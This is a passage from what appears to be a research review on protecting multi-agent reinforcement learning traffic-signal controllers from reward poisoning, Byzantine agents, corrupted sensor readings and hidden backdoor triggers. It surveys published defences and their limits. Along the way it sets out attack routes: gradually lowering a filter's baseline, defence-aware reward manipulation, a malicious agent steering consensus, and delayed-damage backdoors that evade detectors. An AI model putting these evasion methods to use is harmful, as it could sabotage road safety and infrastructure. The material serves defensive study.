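A learner with only one source can compare each new reward with earlier ones. In *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS*, Tashman and Cherkaoui tested this in a different domain and with only one agent, which controlled a simulated wireless network. The agent's reward was mainly the network's data rate. The attacker flipped or shrank the reward whenever the agent's estimated value passed a threshold, and the attack did more harm when the threshold was lower.

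The defence first calculates the mean and standard deviation of ten rewards assumed to be clean. It then clips every new reward to between −2 and 2, and discards the record if the clipped reward is more than two standard deviations from the mean. Rewards that pass go into the training data and update the mean and standard deviation. Under the flipping attack, the defended agent reached a higher and steadier data rate than an undefended one. A stricter limit of one standard deviation also worked.

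The filter probably worked because data rates are positive, so a flipped one stands out. True traffic rewards, however, are often negative. If clean rewards average 0 with a standard deviation of 0.3, the filter accepts anything from −0.6 to 0.6, including both a true 0.3 and a flipped −0.3. Shrunken rewards would pass even more easily, because they move towards the average. Tashman and Cherkaoui expect the filter to handle many kinds of manipulation, but they report results only against flipping. In one of their comparisons without the defence, shrinking rewards did more harm than flipping them.

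An attacker could also lower the filter's baseline gradually. If the mean is 0.3 and the standard deviation is 0.1, the filter accepts a false reward of 0.12. Enough of these false rewards lower the mean, and the filter can then accept even lower ones. A fixed baseline would prevent this, but it would start rejecting true rewards when traffic patterns changed.

### When the attacker changes as little as possible

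Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, study an attacker that changes the true rewards as little as possible while making a target policy beat every alternative by a margin ε. The learner receives only the false rewards, but because the change is minimal, it can work out which true rewards could have led to them.

A single decision with three signal phases shows how this works. The attacker wants north–south to win by 0.10:

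| Phase | True reward | Poisoned reward |
|---|---|---|
| **North–south (target)** | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| **East–west** | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| **Left turns** | 0.10 | 0.10 |

North–south has the highest poisoned reward, so it must be the target if there has been an attack. East–west trails by exactly 0.10, the gap an attacker would leave by changing the rewards as little as possible. Left turns trail by 0.35, more than the attacker needed, so that reward is probably genuine. The false rewards closest to the true ones split the change equally between north–south and east–west, so the true rewards must be 0.45 − x for north–south and 0.35 + x for east–west, where x is zero or more. The learner isn't given the value of x, which is 0.15 here.

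The learner then chooses the policy with the best worst case. If it serves north–south with probability p and east–west with probability q, and never serves left turns, its true average reward is:

0.45p + 0.35q + x(q − p)

The learner needs q to be at least as large as p, because x has no upper limit and the result could otherwise be arbitrarily bad. Under that constraint, the best choice is to serve each phase half the time, which earns 0.40 whatever x is. The attacker's policy would have earned 0.30, and the best policy 0.50.

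For decisions that affect later states, the same reasoning gives:

true rewards = poisoned rewards + Σ α × (ψ′ − ψ†)

Here ψ† is the discounted share of time that the target policy spends on each state-action pair, and ψ′ is the same quantity for a policy that differs from the target in one action. Each α is an unknown nonnegative number. The sum covers only the alternative policies that trail the target by exactly the margin.

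Banihashem and colleagues' defence guarantees that the defended policy's true score is at least as high as its score on the poisoned rewards, so the operator can calculate a minimum true score without knowing the true rewards. The defended policy can still do worse than the attacker's policy in some environments. In a test with four states, the true scores were −0.42 for the attacker's policy, 0.03 for the defended policy and 0.34 for the best policy.

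If the learner doesn't know the attacker's margin, it has to assume an upper limit. If it assumes at most 0.05 in the traffic example, it finds no lead that small, concludes that the rewards are genuine and adopts the attacker's policy. Assuming too high a limit does no harm if there was an attack, because the smallest lead reveals the true margin. But if there was no attack, and 0.45 and 0.35 were the true rewards, a learner that assumed a limit of 0.10 or more would still split its time and earn 0.40 instead of 0.45. In this example the defence gains 0.10 if there was an attack and loses 0.05 if there wasn't, so it is worth using only if the chance of an attack is above one in three.

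An attacker who knows about the defence could exploit it. Suppose the attacker also raises the false reward for left turns to 0.40. Left turns then trail by only 0.05, so the learner treats them as suspect instead of east–west and splits its time between north–south and left turns. The true reward is then 0.20, which is worse than with no defence. The guarantee doesn't apply because the attacker has changed the rewards more than it needed to. Banihashem and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt and leave the problem to future work.

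Noise also makes the defence less reliable. It looks for leads that match the margin to within 0.0001, and random errors added after the attack hid some of these matches. Widening the tolerance to 0.1 helped with noisy rewards, but without noise it can flag innocent alternatives. Traffic rewards are noisy, and the method also needs a finite list of states and known transition probabilities.

The idea might extend to teams, because the smallest successful attack in Wu, McMahan and colleagues' two-agent game also left every target action exactly 0.1 ahead of its alternative. But Banihashem and colleagues' proof covers only one learner.

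### When only a small share of the data is false

Other defences assume only a limit on how much of the data is false. The attacker may inspect the whole log and replace a share ε of the records with anything. The learner still works backwards from the last decision, but it uses robust regression instead of ordinary regression, for example by dropping the records that fit worst. Many of these methods also lower the estimated value of actions that the log covers poorly.

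Some error always remains. Suppose a log covers eight phases equally, and the reward is 1 if the queue clears and 0 if it doesn't. An attacker who can alter 1% of the log can alter 8% of the records for one phase. If that phase truly clears the queue half the time, the attacker can lower the logged rate to 42%. The result looks exactly like an unaltered log of a phase that clears the queue 42% of the time, so no statistical method can tell them apart. A longer log doesn't help if the attacker can still alter 1% of it.

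In *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) proved a general form of this limit for one learner. In a linear Markov decision process with d features, the worst-case loss is at least proportional to d × ε, even if the attacker changes only rewards.

More data helps if the attacker's total change is fixed. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, assume a limit on total corruption rather than on the share of corrupted records. Their method weights records by how uncertain they are, and the extra error is inversely proportional to the number of episodes, so a hundred times as many episodes cuts it to a hundredth.

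Ye and colleagues assume that the learner knows the total corruption. Zhang and colleagues' method needs to know ε, the share of the data that is corrupted, when the log doesn't cover the whole problem, and they proved that no method can adapt to an unknown ε in that case. A city would rarely know either the share or the total, so it would have to guess, and the guarantee wouldn't hold if it guessed wrong.

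Computing time is a further constraint when a controller has more features than training records. Tran, Nika and colleagues (2025) studied this case for one learner in *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness*, assuming that only a few features matter. When the log covers only one good policy, the most accurate robust regression they consider is impractically slow. Its squared error from corruption is proportional to ε, the fraction of the data that is corrupted, while that of a fast alternative is proportional to √ε. If 1% of the data is false, those factors are 0.01 and 0.1. They also found that the usual penalty for poorly covered actions can become so large that the guarantee is useless, and they avoid this with an actor-critic method.

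### Several learners and one corrupted log

With several agents, the log must show both good joint behaviour and what happens when any one agent does something different. Otherwise, the learners can't determine whether that agent would gain by changing its action. A log that shows both has unilateral coverage. If five junctions each have nine possible adjustments, unilateral coverage of a single decision requires 41 joint actions: the equilibrium and eight alternatives for each junction. Full coverage, the simplest form of uniform coverage, requires all 59,049.

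Nika and colleagues' 2024 study covers two agents with directly opposed interests. If the attacker changes only rewards and next states, leaving the recorded states and actions alone, the remaining error is proportional to ε, which is encouraging for defending against reward poisoning. If the attacker can change everything, it can destroy the records that provide the coverage, and the general guarantee weakens to √ε.

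The newest of these results covers any number of agents, whose interests may conflict or coincide. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, study a log of comparisons instead of numerical rewards. Each sample has two recorded episodes and states which one each agent prefers. The learner estimates each agent's rewards robustly from these preferences, estimates the values of possible policies, and looks for a joint policy with a small Nash gap. The Nash gap adds up how much each agent could gain by changing only its own policy. With n agents and m samples, the limits on the gap are roughly:

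- n × ε + n ÷ √m with uniform coverage
- n × √ε + n ÷ √m with unilateral coverage

For five agents and 1% corruption, the first terms are 0.05 and 0.5, before multiplying by factors that depend on the problem and can be enormous. With uniform coverage, one of these factors grows exponentially with the number of decisions in an episode and is at least 22,000 for ten decisions. The resulting bounds are upper limits, so the real loss may be far smaller, but they are too loose to certify an hour of traffic control.

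Finding such a policy can also take far too long, because the basic method compares every possible joint policy. Nika and colleagues therefore offer a faster version that finds a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which agents can coordinate their choices and none would gain by committing in advance to a policy of its own. The faster version has almost the same guarantee under unilateral coverage. They ran no experiments and leave open whether the √ε limit can be improved and how to extend the method beyond linear models.

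For signals with a common goal, a small Nash gap is a weak guarantee of good performance. Suppose a team earns 3 if two signals both choose action 1, 1 if both choose action 2, and 0 if they differ. When both choose action 2, neither can gain by switching alone, so the Nash gap is zero, although the team earns a third of what it could. A robust method could therefore meet its guarantee and still leave traffic badly coordinated. The proof also concerns false preferences, so it supports the general approach, but the method has not been tested as a defence against false traffic rewards.

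### Does general robustness training help?

Robustness training prepares agents for disturbances, often by exposing them to some while they learn. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviews several forms, including adversarial training, in which an opponent chooses the disturbances. But preparing for one kind of disturbance may not help with another.

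Li and colleagues, whose measure of recovery from a disturbed state came up earlier, tested this on an unusually large scale. Their 18 tasks, three of them in traffic, came from four simulated environments: robot hands, groups of drones, voltage control and traffic signals in SUMO. For each task they trained agents under 34 configurations, changing one of 15 hyperparameters (settings chosen before training) at a time. With five random seeds and 27 evaluations per trained team, they ran 82,620 experiments.

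One evaluation had no disturbance, and the others measured robustness and recovery under 13 types of disturbance: six to observations, six to actions and one to the environment. Better cooperation was associated with greater robustness to mild disturbances, but the association weakened as disturbances became more severe. Robustness to one type of disturbance poorly predicted robustness to another. Agents that coped with small disturbances to the whole team could fail when one member suffered a large one.

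Three standard settings made the agents less robust: parameter sharing, generalised advantage estimation (which combines advantages over several steps) and PopArt (which rescales the critic's targets as the size of the rewards changes). In a further analysis, however, parameter sharing helped when the agents were alike. Stopping training early and giving the critic a higher learning rate than the actor usually helped. Part of the benefit of early stopping comes from the selection method, because Li and colleagues chose the saved policy by its measured cooperation, robustness and recovery, and compared it with the final one.

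The best settings for each task raised robustness by an average of 35%. They also improved agents trained with ERNIE, a general robustness method, by an average of 66%.

None of the 13 conditions altered the training rewards. Li and colleagues trained the agents, then froze the policies and disturbed them. The study is good evidence that one kind of robustness doesn't imply another, but it doesn't show whether any setting protects against reward poisoning. Some of its advice could backfire. A critic that learns faster might also learn false rewards faster, and early stopping would pick the wrong policy if the scores used to choose it were false.

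Training against false rewards themselves is more promising. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) studies an agent that adapts to a new task by reading a record of its recent actions and rewards, without changing its network weights. During training, a separate attacker for each task learns to corrupt that record while the agent learns to do well despite the corruption. The training objective uses the agent's true rewards, so the agent learns to rely less on the reported ones. A city could in principle do the same in a trusted simulator before letting a controller adapt on the street. But the method was designed for a single agent, and it would not protect the controller if the attacker could also change the rewards in the simulator.

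## Can networked agents learn when some messages or agents are false?

Networked agents can still learn, but how well depends on whether the attacker controls the links between agents or the agents themselves. If only a few links carry false messages and the network has enough spare routes, agents can learn exactly what they would have learned without an attack. If some agents misreport their private rewards, no algorithm can always recover the average of the honest agents' rewards.

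### Learning by averaging with neighbours

In consensus learning, each agent sees only its own reward. It repeatedly averages its estimates with its neighbours', so all the agents come to judge actions by the team's average reward. This needs no central server.

Kar, Moura and Poor (2012), in *QD-Learning*, introduced a version based on Q-learning. They minimise costs, but the equivalent update for rewards is:

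Qᵢ(s, a) ← Qᵢ(s, a) − β × Σ (Qᵢ(s, a) − Qⱼ(s, a)) + α × (rᵢ + γ max Qᵢ(s′, a′) − Qᵢ(s, a))

The sum covers agent i's neighbours j. The β term moves the agent's estimate towards its neighbours' estimates, and the α term is ordinary Q-learning on the agent's own reward.

In an earlier example, a decision improved traffic at intersection A by 0.3 but worsened it at intersection B by 0.5. If later rewards don't matter, A's estimate starts at 0.3 and B's at −0.5. With β at 0.1, the neighbour term lowers A's estimate by 0.08 to 0.22 and raises B's by 0.08 to −0.42. The two changes cancel, so the average stays at −0.1, the value both agents should reach. A's own reward keeps moving its estimate back towards 0.3, so α has to shrink faster than β as training continues. A then learns that the decision is bad for the pair without seeing B's reward.

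Kar and colleagues proved that every agent reaches the optimal values if the network is connected on average and every action keeps recurring in every state. They also assume that a remote controller chooses the actions and that each agent observes the full state and knows every action. Most later work also assumes that agents observe the full state. Controllers at real junctions observe only part of the network, so these guarantees apply to an idealised form of traffic control.

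### One agent can steer the whole network

Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta (2021) proved in *Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning* that one malicious agent can make all the others optimise its objective. They studied a consensus actor-critic method, in which agents average the parameters of their critics and of their estimates of the team reward. The malicious agent trains on its own reward, which it may also falsify. It sends its parameters to its neighbours but skips the averaging step.

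Suppose three honest agents have estimates of 10, 11 and 12, and a malicious agent always sends 100. If we ignore new rewards, each honest agent averages all four numbers and gets 33.25. Their estimates rise to 49.9 in the next round and reach 95 after ten rounds. They keep approaching 100 because the malicious agent never changes its value. Adding honest agents diluted a poisoned agent's influence in the federated tests, but here it only slows the process. With 99 honest agents, the estimates take nearly 300 rounds to reach 95.

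Figura and colleagues also simulated five agents on a grid of 36 cells, where each had to reach its own target without collisions. After 200 training episodes, all five reached their targets when there was no attacker, but only the attacker reached its target when there was one.

### Why trimming leaves an error

An honest agent can protect itself by dropping the highest and lowest estimates before averaging. If the honest estimates are 10, 11 and 12 and an attacker sends 100, the agent averages 11 and 12 to get 11.5. This is much closer to the honest mean of 11 than the 33.25 it would get by averaging all four. The remaining error comes from dropping the honest 10 along with the 100. The attacker can still choose the direction of the error, because any number above 12 gives 11.5 and any number below 10 gives 10.5.

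An error of 0.5 can change a decision. If an agent values a phase at 11.5 when it is really worth 11, it will prefer that phase to one that it correctly values at 11.3. If the other phase is worth 13, the error makes no difference. Xie, Mou and Sundaram (2021), in *Towards Resilience for Multi-Agent QD-Learning*, proved more generally that with their filter, the honest agents' values end up near the optimal ones. The policy is guaranteed to be optimal only in states where the values of the actions are far enough apart.

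Trimming can also cause an error even when it removes every false value. In the two-junction example, suppose A drops B's estimate as too low, but B keeps A's. A stays at 0.3 while B rises to −0.42, so the average moves from −0.1 to −0.06. The changes no longer cancel because information flows only from A to B. When links are one-way and change over time, even without an attacker, Xie and colleagues guarantee only that the error won't exceed the largest difference between any two agents' private optimal values. That difference could be large for junctions that compete for the same road space.

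Trimming a critic's parameters one at a time also lets an attacker bias many parameters while keeping each within the accepted range, as Figura, Lin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*. If a critic's estimate is a weighted sum of 40 features that each equal 1, shifting every weight by 0.5 shifts the estimate by 20. Their method first reduces each neighbour's parameters to a single number and then trims those numbers, which leaves the attacker much less room to bias the estimate. They guarantee only that the honest agents' policies end up within a bounded distance of a locally optimal one, and their proof assumes that the attackers' own policies eventually stop changing.

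### Lies that look like honest differences

Trimming discards the 100 because it is extreme, but an honest junction with unusual traffic could have sent it. This ambiguity has no general solution. *On the Hardness of Decentralized Multi-Agent Policy Evaluation under Byzantine Attacks* (Hairi, Fang and colleagues, 2024) proves that no algorithm can always recover the honest agents' average reward if rewards are private and even one agent may be Byzantine. A Byzantine agent can send any message to any other agent.

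Their argument uses four agents with private rewards of 10, 11, 12 and 100. The honest agents' average reward is 11 if the agent with 100 is Byzantine, and 41 if the agent with 10 is. If the Byzantine agent behaves exactly as an honest agent with its reward would, the agents with 11 and 12 receive identical messages in both cases. They must then reach the same answer in both, so they are wrong in at least one. Longer training doesn't help, and neither does linking every agent to every other.

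A weaker goal is to learn some weighted average of the honest agents' rewards. Hairi and colleagues proved that with h honest agents and up to f Byzantine ones, no algorithm can guarantee a positive weight for more than h − f honest agents. With three honest agents and one Byzantine agent, that limit is two. Trimming reached it in the example by keeping 11 and 12. In traffic control, an honest junction with unusual needs may therefore have no influence on what the team learns.

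Hairi and colleagues also tested trimming in a simulation with ten agents, two of them malicious. The agents only had to estimate the value of a fixed random policy. Trimming performed best overall against three attacks. With Krum, a rule that selects the parameters closest to most of the others, the agents agreed on poor estimates. Agreement among signal controllers is therefore weak evidence that they have learned correctly.

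### Checking messages by a second route

Exact learning becomes possible again if every agent is honest and the attacker controls only links. An agent can then compare copies of the same message that arrived by different routes. Lee and Panagou (2026), in *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Multi-Agent Q-Learning*, published an algorithm in April that does this. It reaches the optimal values even if an attacker controls up to F links in each round of communication. Each update has four steps:

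1. Every agent sends its Q value, labelled with its identity, to its neighbours.
2. Every agent relays the labelled values it received, discarding any label that appeared more than once.
3. An agent accepts another agent's value only if at least 3F + 1 identical copies arrive.
4. The agent runs the consensus update with the values it accepted.

The number of copies needed depends on how many the attacker can falsify through F links. If F is 1, the attacker can send false values to the agents at both ends of the link in the first round, and each then relays the false value it received. In the second round, the attacker can alter one more copy. At most three copies are therefore false, so four matching copies must be true.

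For the true value to get through, two agents also need seven routes between them, counting each shared neighbour as one route and a direct link as another. The attacker can spoil two copies in the first round and one in the second, which leaves the required four. In general, the pairs of agents with at least 6F + 1 routes must connect the whole network, and every other pair must have no routes. The second condition stops the attacker from making one agent accept a value while the other rejects the reply. The exchange therefore stays two-way, and the changes cancel as they do in ordinary consensus learning.

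Lee and Panagou show how to build such a network from 6F + 1 hubs, which link to each other and to every other agent. With ten agents and one attacked link, the network needs 42 of the 45 possible links. An agent with nine neighbours may relay nine values to each of them, so one update across this network can require 798 transmitted values, compared with 84 for ordinary consensus learning.

In their test on this network, ten agents learned which pair of robots to assign to each of six tasks, while the attacker replaced values with 10,000. The new algorithm found the best pair for all six tasks, while a version of Xie and colleagues' filter chose the wrong pair for four. The attack was crude, but the proof holds whatever the attacker sends.

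None of this contradicts Hairi and colleagues' result, because a lying agent would send the same lie along every route, so the copies would match.

### Extending the check to actor-critic learning

A Q table is impractical for a network of junctions, so the version in *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee and Panagou, 2026), published in September, is more relevant to traffic. Agents exchange the parameters of their critics and reward estimates and check them by the same two-hop method. If an attacker can alter one transmission per update, two agents need only three routes and accept two matching copies. Three routes are enough partly because the attacker is weaker than in the April algorithm, where F limited the attacked links in each round. Here, F limits the altered transmissions in both rounds together.

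The proof shows that critics that are linear in their features reach the same values as they would without an attack, but the simulation used neural networks. Ten robots learned to form a circle around a landmark, with one or two false links and five random seeds. They earned about as much reward as a team without an attacker, while teams that used trimming or Figura and colleagues' single-number method earned less.

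### When the false part is the action

Checking messages does not help if the compromised agents send no false ones. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (Sun and Wang, August 2026) studies a team in which one central program chooses every agent's action. Some agents secretly replace their assigned action with another. The program observes the true rewards and states, but not which agents are compromised or what they did.

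The aim is a plan that performs well against the worst those agents could do. For example, suppose the second of two traffic signals is compromised. During training it always serves east–west, and the team earns a reward of 1 whatever the first signal does. If the second signal served north–south instead, one of the first signal's two phases would still earn 1 and the other would earn 0. The team can't learn from the training data which phase is safe, because the second signal never served north–south during training.

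Sun and Wang proved that this problem is unavoidable. They define a plan's shortfall as the gap between its worst-case guarantee and that of the best possible plan. For any learning algorithm, there is a case in which the expected total shortfall over K episodes is at least K/2, even though the rewards received in training show no loss. Good training rewards therefore do not prove that a plan is safe against an attacker who has yet to act.

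Their own algorithm does better when the attacker shows its worst behaviour during training, because the total shortfall grows only with the square root of K, apart from logarithmic factors. But the guarantee is far too loose for traffic. For two junctions with eight phases each, 1,000 states and 360 decisions per episode, it gives no useful bound until after more than 10¹⁷ episodes. The algorithm also relies on a planning step for which they give no efficient method.

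### Filtering updates at a server

In federated learning, the agents have to trust a server, but the server can filter their updates before combining them. In an earlier example, one poisoned update of −0.35 outweighed three honest updates of 0.1 in the average, but the median would have been 0.1. A median across sixteen controllers would also have been unaffected by the single infinite weight that ruined their average. Hairi and colleagues note another advantage of using a server. A Byzantine agent can send the server only one version of an update, whereas in a decentralised network it can send each neighbour a different version.

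Taking the median also doesn't show whether an unusual value is false or reflects an honest difference. If the −0.35 came from an honest junction beside a fire station, the server would ignore that junction's needs.

*When to Intervene?* (October 2026) studies attacks on federated reinforcement learning with 30 agents, ten of them Byzantine. Its defences include taking the median of each parameter and FedPG-BR, which compares the direction and size of each update with a robust reference. The attacker intervenes only in states selected by how uncertain the policy is. It makes each false update the same size as an honest one, so a filter that checked only size would miss it.

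The study also includes an ensemble of five policies, each trained by a separate group of six agents. Every group has two Byzantine agents, so they influence every policy, and the ensemble depends on the filter inside each group. Grouping would help more if the attackers were concentrated, because putting all ten in two groups would leave the other three groups with none.

### Could a street grid support these checks?

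A grid of junctions fails the conditions for all of the decentralised guarantees if each junction exchanges messages only with the next one in each direction. Adjacent junctions have only their direct link as a route, because they have no neighbour in common. Diagonal neighbours have two routes, the most of any pair. Lee and Panagou's September method needs three routes to cope with one altered transmission, and their April method needs seven. The April method also needs four matching copies of a value, which would never arrive in this grid, so every junction would learn alone.

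Xie and colleagues' filter and Figura and colleagues' single-number method require a different property, r-robustness. A network is r-robust if, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with r or more neighbours outside its own group. Tolerating one Byzantine neighbour requires an r of 3. When the grid is split into western and eastern halves, no junction has more than one neighbour in the other half, so the grid is only 1-robust, however large it is.

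These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a method might still work on a network that fails them. Adding a few links may not be enough to satisfy them. With one altered transmission, the September method requires every pair to have either at least r routes or at most r − 3, where r is 3 or more. If diagonal neighbours also had links, some pairs would have one route and others two, three or five, and no value of r would meet this requirement.

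A grid of sixteen junctions has 24 road links, but the hub design would need 42 message links for the September method and 84 for the April one. Message links don't have to follow the roads, so a city could provide them over fibre or a mobile network. The routes would have to be physically separate, because if all the messages passed through one switch, an attacker who controlled it could alter every copy.

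### An honest agent with a false reward

Even a perfect message check can't correct a reward that was already false when the agent learned from it. If a tampered detector turns one junction's reward from 0.3 into −0.3, the junction's controller still follows every rule, but it updates its estimate with the false reward and sends the result to its neighbours. They relay it accurately, so all the copies match and the other agents accept it, even though matching copies show only that the junction sent the message.

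The team then learns the best policy for the wrong average reward. In the earlier example, where the reward was averaged over sixteen junctions, an error of this size was larger than the true difference between one junction's two phases.

Two-hop checks can do worse than trimming here because they keep every verified value, however extreme. If the detector produced a reward of −1,000, the average across sixteen junctions would fall by about 62.5. Trimming would probably discard such an estimate, although it might also discard an unusual estimate from an honest junction. Taking the median of several sensors' readings, as described earlier, could remove the false reward before the controller learns from it.

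## Can a compromised controller be detected and contained after training?

A compromised controller can sometimes be detected and contained after training, but an operator has to look for three different problems: corrupted sensor readings, a signal that behaves abnormally, and a policy that learned the wrong behaviour from false rewards. A method that finds one can miss the others. For example, a poisoned policy may receive accurate readings and behave exactly as it did when engineers installed it.

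### Finding a misbehaving signal

*BARD-MARL* (Murimi, June 2026) provides the most direct evidence from traffic control. It presents a detector for traffic signals that communicate. The detector works with BayesG, a controller in which each signal learns which neighbours' information to use. It examines what each signal did and leaves the controller unchanged.

The detector summarises each signal's behaviour by sorting all observations into eight typical traffic situations, pairing each with the phase the signal chose, and recording how often one pair follows another. A signal stuck on one phase can produce at most eight pairs, while one that uses four phases can produce 32. The detector also measures how far each signal's use of its communication links differs from a preset level. An algorithm called Isolation Forest then repeatedly splits the signals into groups at random, and scores a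 signal as more unusual if it ends up alone after fewer splits.

Murimi tested grids of 25 and 100 signals in SUMO and compromised 10%, 20% or 30% of them. The compromised signals served one fixed phase, received inverted queue readings, received noisy readings, or all pushed the same phase together. These are the main results, each with 10% of signals compromised:

| Signals | Attack | Evidence used | AUC-ROC | F1 |
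|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | Inverted queue readings | Behaviour and communication, averaged | 0.843 | 0.50 |
| 25 | Coordinated phases | Behaviour only | 0.917 | 0.48 |
| 100 | One fixed phase | Behaviour and communication, in one model | 0.982 | 0.76 |
| 100 | Coordinated phases | Behaviour and communication, in one model | 0.982 | 0.78 |

AUC-ROC is the chance that the detector ranks a randomly chosen bad signal as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. With ten bad signals among 100, there are 900 pairs of one bad and one honest signal, so a score of 0.982 means the detector ranks about 16 pairs in the wrong order.

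A city using the detector would also have to choose a threshold for flagging signals, because it wouldn't know the true share of bad ones. Murimi gave the detector that share, and it flagged that many signals, so F1 equals the share of flagged signals that were bad. On the large grid, the detector found seven or eight of the ten bad signals and wrongly flagged two or three good ones. On the small grid, about half of the signals it flagged were good.

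The table shows the best results from three versions of the detector. Across all attacks, the version that combined all the evidence in one model averaged 0.581 on the small grid and 0.727 on the large one. The version that scored 0.843 against inverted readings averaged 0.388 against the same attack on the large grid, which is worse than guessing. A simpler check of whether messages were consistent did slightly better than the one-model version on the small grid, averaging 0.632 versus 0.612 over the three attacks Murimi tested with both. Murimi reasonably concludes that the useful evidence depends on the attack.

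Murimi also tried cutting the communication links of flagged signals. This failed to meet preset success criteria across all conditions, and in one case with noisy readings it did statistically significant harm. A compromised signal also still controls its own junction after its links are cut.

All of these attacks began after training, so the scores don't measure how well the detector finds poisoned policies. The detector looks for signals that differ from the rest. If all the signals share one neural network that was trained on false rewards, they may all be wrong in the same way, and none would stand out. The detector might also flag an uncompromised junction because its traffic is unusual.

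### Restoring corrupted readings

MDRC, a system presented in September by Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), sits between the sensors and the controller. It relies on a separate detector to flag suspect readings, then estimates the true readings with a diffusion model, a neural network trained to remove noise from data. If some sensors have failed, MDRC keeps the readings from the working sensors and uses them, along with the preceding readings and the last signal phase, to fill in the rest.

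In CityFlow simulations, MDRC shortened average travel times compared with RobustLight, an earlier recovery method, by 6.8% when attackers distorted sensor readings and by 12.75% when sensors failed. But MDRC did worse in one Jinan test with half the sensors missing, where average travel time under a max-pressure controller was 912 seconds with MDRC and 756 with RobustLight.

The benefit also depends on the detector's accuracy. In another Jinan test with half the sensors missing, average travel time was 704 seconds without recovery, 485 when the detector found 60% of the missing channels, and 386 when it found 80%. Li and colleagues did not test false alarms, which would cause the system to replace good readings with estimates.

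They also connected roadside radars, a computer and a commercial signal controller at a real junction. Over 9.16 hours and 32,389 one-second cycles, the system had a decision available 99.79% of the time and never recommended anything outside the signal plan. However, they timed MDRC separately. It took about 28 milliseconds per estimate, and the rest of the system took about 10 milliseconds more. The test is good evidence that MDRC is fast enough for a street controller, but not that it keeps traffic moving during an attack.

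Li and colleagues exclude attacks on rewards, training data and model parameters, and MDRC couldn't repair the damage from such attacks. In the earlier sign-flip example, a false reward made the agent prefer the wrong phase, and it would still choose that phase if its readings were accurate. Restoring the readings could even make matters worse if the agent had learned from inflated vehicle counts, because it would then underestimate true queues.

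### Searching for hidden triggers

A defender can look for a backdoor by searching for its trigger, meaning inputs that make the policy fail. In *PolicyCleanse*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2022) did this for simulated two-player contests such as races and sumo wrestling. They trained an opponent that earned more reward when the suspect agent earned less. The opponent stopped after a few moves, and they watched the suspect for another 50 steps because the failure often took time to develop.

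For each type of agent and contest, they tested 50 backdoored agents and 50 clean ones. They classified every agent correctly by repeating the search from many random starting conditions. They acknowledge that an attacker who adapts to the method could weaken it, but argue that adapting would also make the backdoor less effective and easier to notice.

*Plan2Cleanse* replaces the trained opponent with a tree search, which tries sequences of actions in a simulator and spends more time on those that do the most harm. In a race between simulated humanoids, it found a trigger from 99.7% of starting conditions, compared with 60.9% for PolicyCleanse given the same number of episodes. In a simulated mobile network with a backdoor that rarely activated, the figures were 73.5% and 12.1%. However, a policy may still contain a backdoor even if the search finds no trigger.

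Both methods rely on detecting a large fall in reward, so they could miss harmful behaviour if the reward program is poisoned. They might also miss a backdoor that gives one car a green light, because helping one car barely changes the total delay over an hour.

In cooperating teams, a delay between trigger and damage can make a backdoor harder to detect. This delay usually hid Fang and colleagues' StarCraft backdoor from the BIRD detector. It also prevented two methods that examine the network's internal activity from separating 28,000 clean samples from 950 poisoned ones. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2024) reports more success with internal activity in the Atari game Breakout. The activity was distinct whenever a trigger was present, even though the triggers blended in with normal images. That test involved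 a single agent and looked for the trigger itself, so the result may not carry over to delayed damage in a team.

### Removing a backdoor

Retraining on ordinary experience may leave a policy's response to the trigger unchanged, because that experience may never include the trigger. PolicyCleanse therefore retrains the agent using the triggers it finds. It searches for better actions in the recorded failures, then trains the agent to imitate these along with its normal play. This raised win rates by at least 3% more than an earlier fine-tuning method did.

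*Plan2Cleanse* leaves the policy unchanged but, when an opponent's move resembles a known trigger, simulates alternatives and picks the best. Under attack, the humanoid's win rate rose from 34.7% to 53.3%, higher than a clean agent's 47.0%. But in a race between four-legged robots, it reached 31.3%, while PolicyCleanse reached 40.3%. Each corrected decision in these races took about 2,000 simulated steps.

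Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, watch for changes in how likely the policy is to choose each action. In the single-agent version, the score for a decision is:

½ × Σ ((p − μ) ÷ σ)²

Here p is the probability of an action, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of p in clean runs. If a phase has a mean probability of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1, a jump to 0.9 adds 4.5 to the score. After five high scores in a row, the program starts replacing about half of the policy's choices with the usual action for that point in the episode.

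Yu and colleagues compared repairs on cooperative teams in which the harmful behaviour starts as soon as the trigger appears. These are the win rates with the trigger present for QMIX and COMA, another cooperative algorithm:

| Defence | QMIX | COMA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.9% | 35.7% |
| Ordinary retraining | 82.6% | 82.3% |
| BIRD | 95.1% | 93.6% |
| SHINE | 98.6% | 88.1% |
| BehaviorGuard | 96.9% | 94.2% |

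Without the trigger, the undefended teams won 99.1% and 95.1% of the time. BIRD did well here but poorly against Fang and colleagues' backdoor, so a defence's score on one attack is a poor guide to its score on another. SHINE, which reconstructs the trigger and then retrains the policy, also needs independent confirmation. *Plan2Cleanse* reports a failed attempt to reproduce SHINE's published Atari results, even with the official code and advice from SHINE's first author.

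BehaviorGuard has two weaknesses that matter for traffic. At one decision every ten seconds, the single-agent version would let four harmful decisions through before it could act, which may be all an attacker's car needs. It also relies on clean runs for its baseline. If false rewards had damaged a controller's everyday behaviour and the operator used that controller's own records as the baseline, the damage would look normal. Yu and colleagues leave to future work attackers who deliberately minimise the change in behaviour.

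### Limiting the damage

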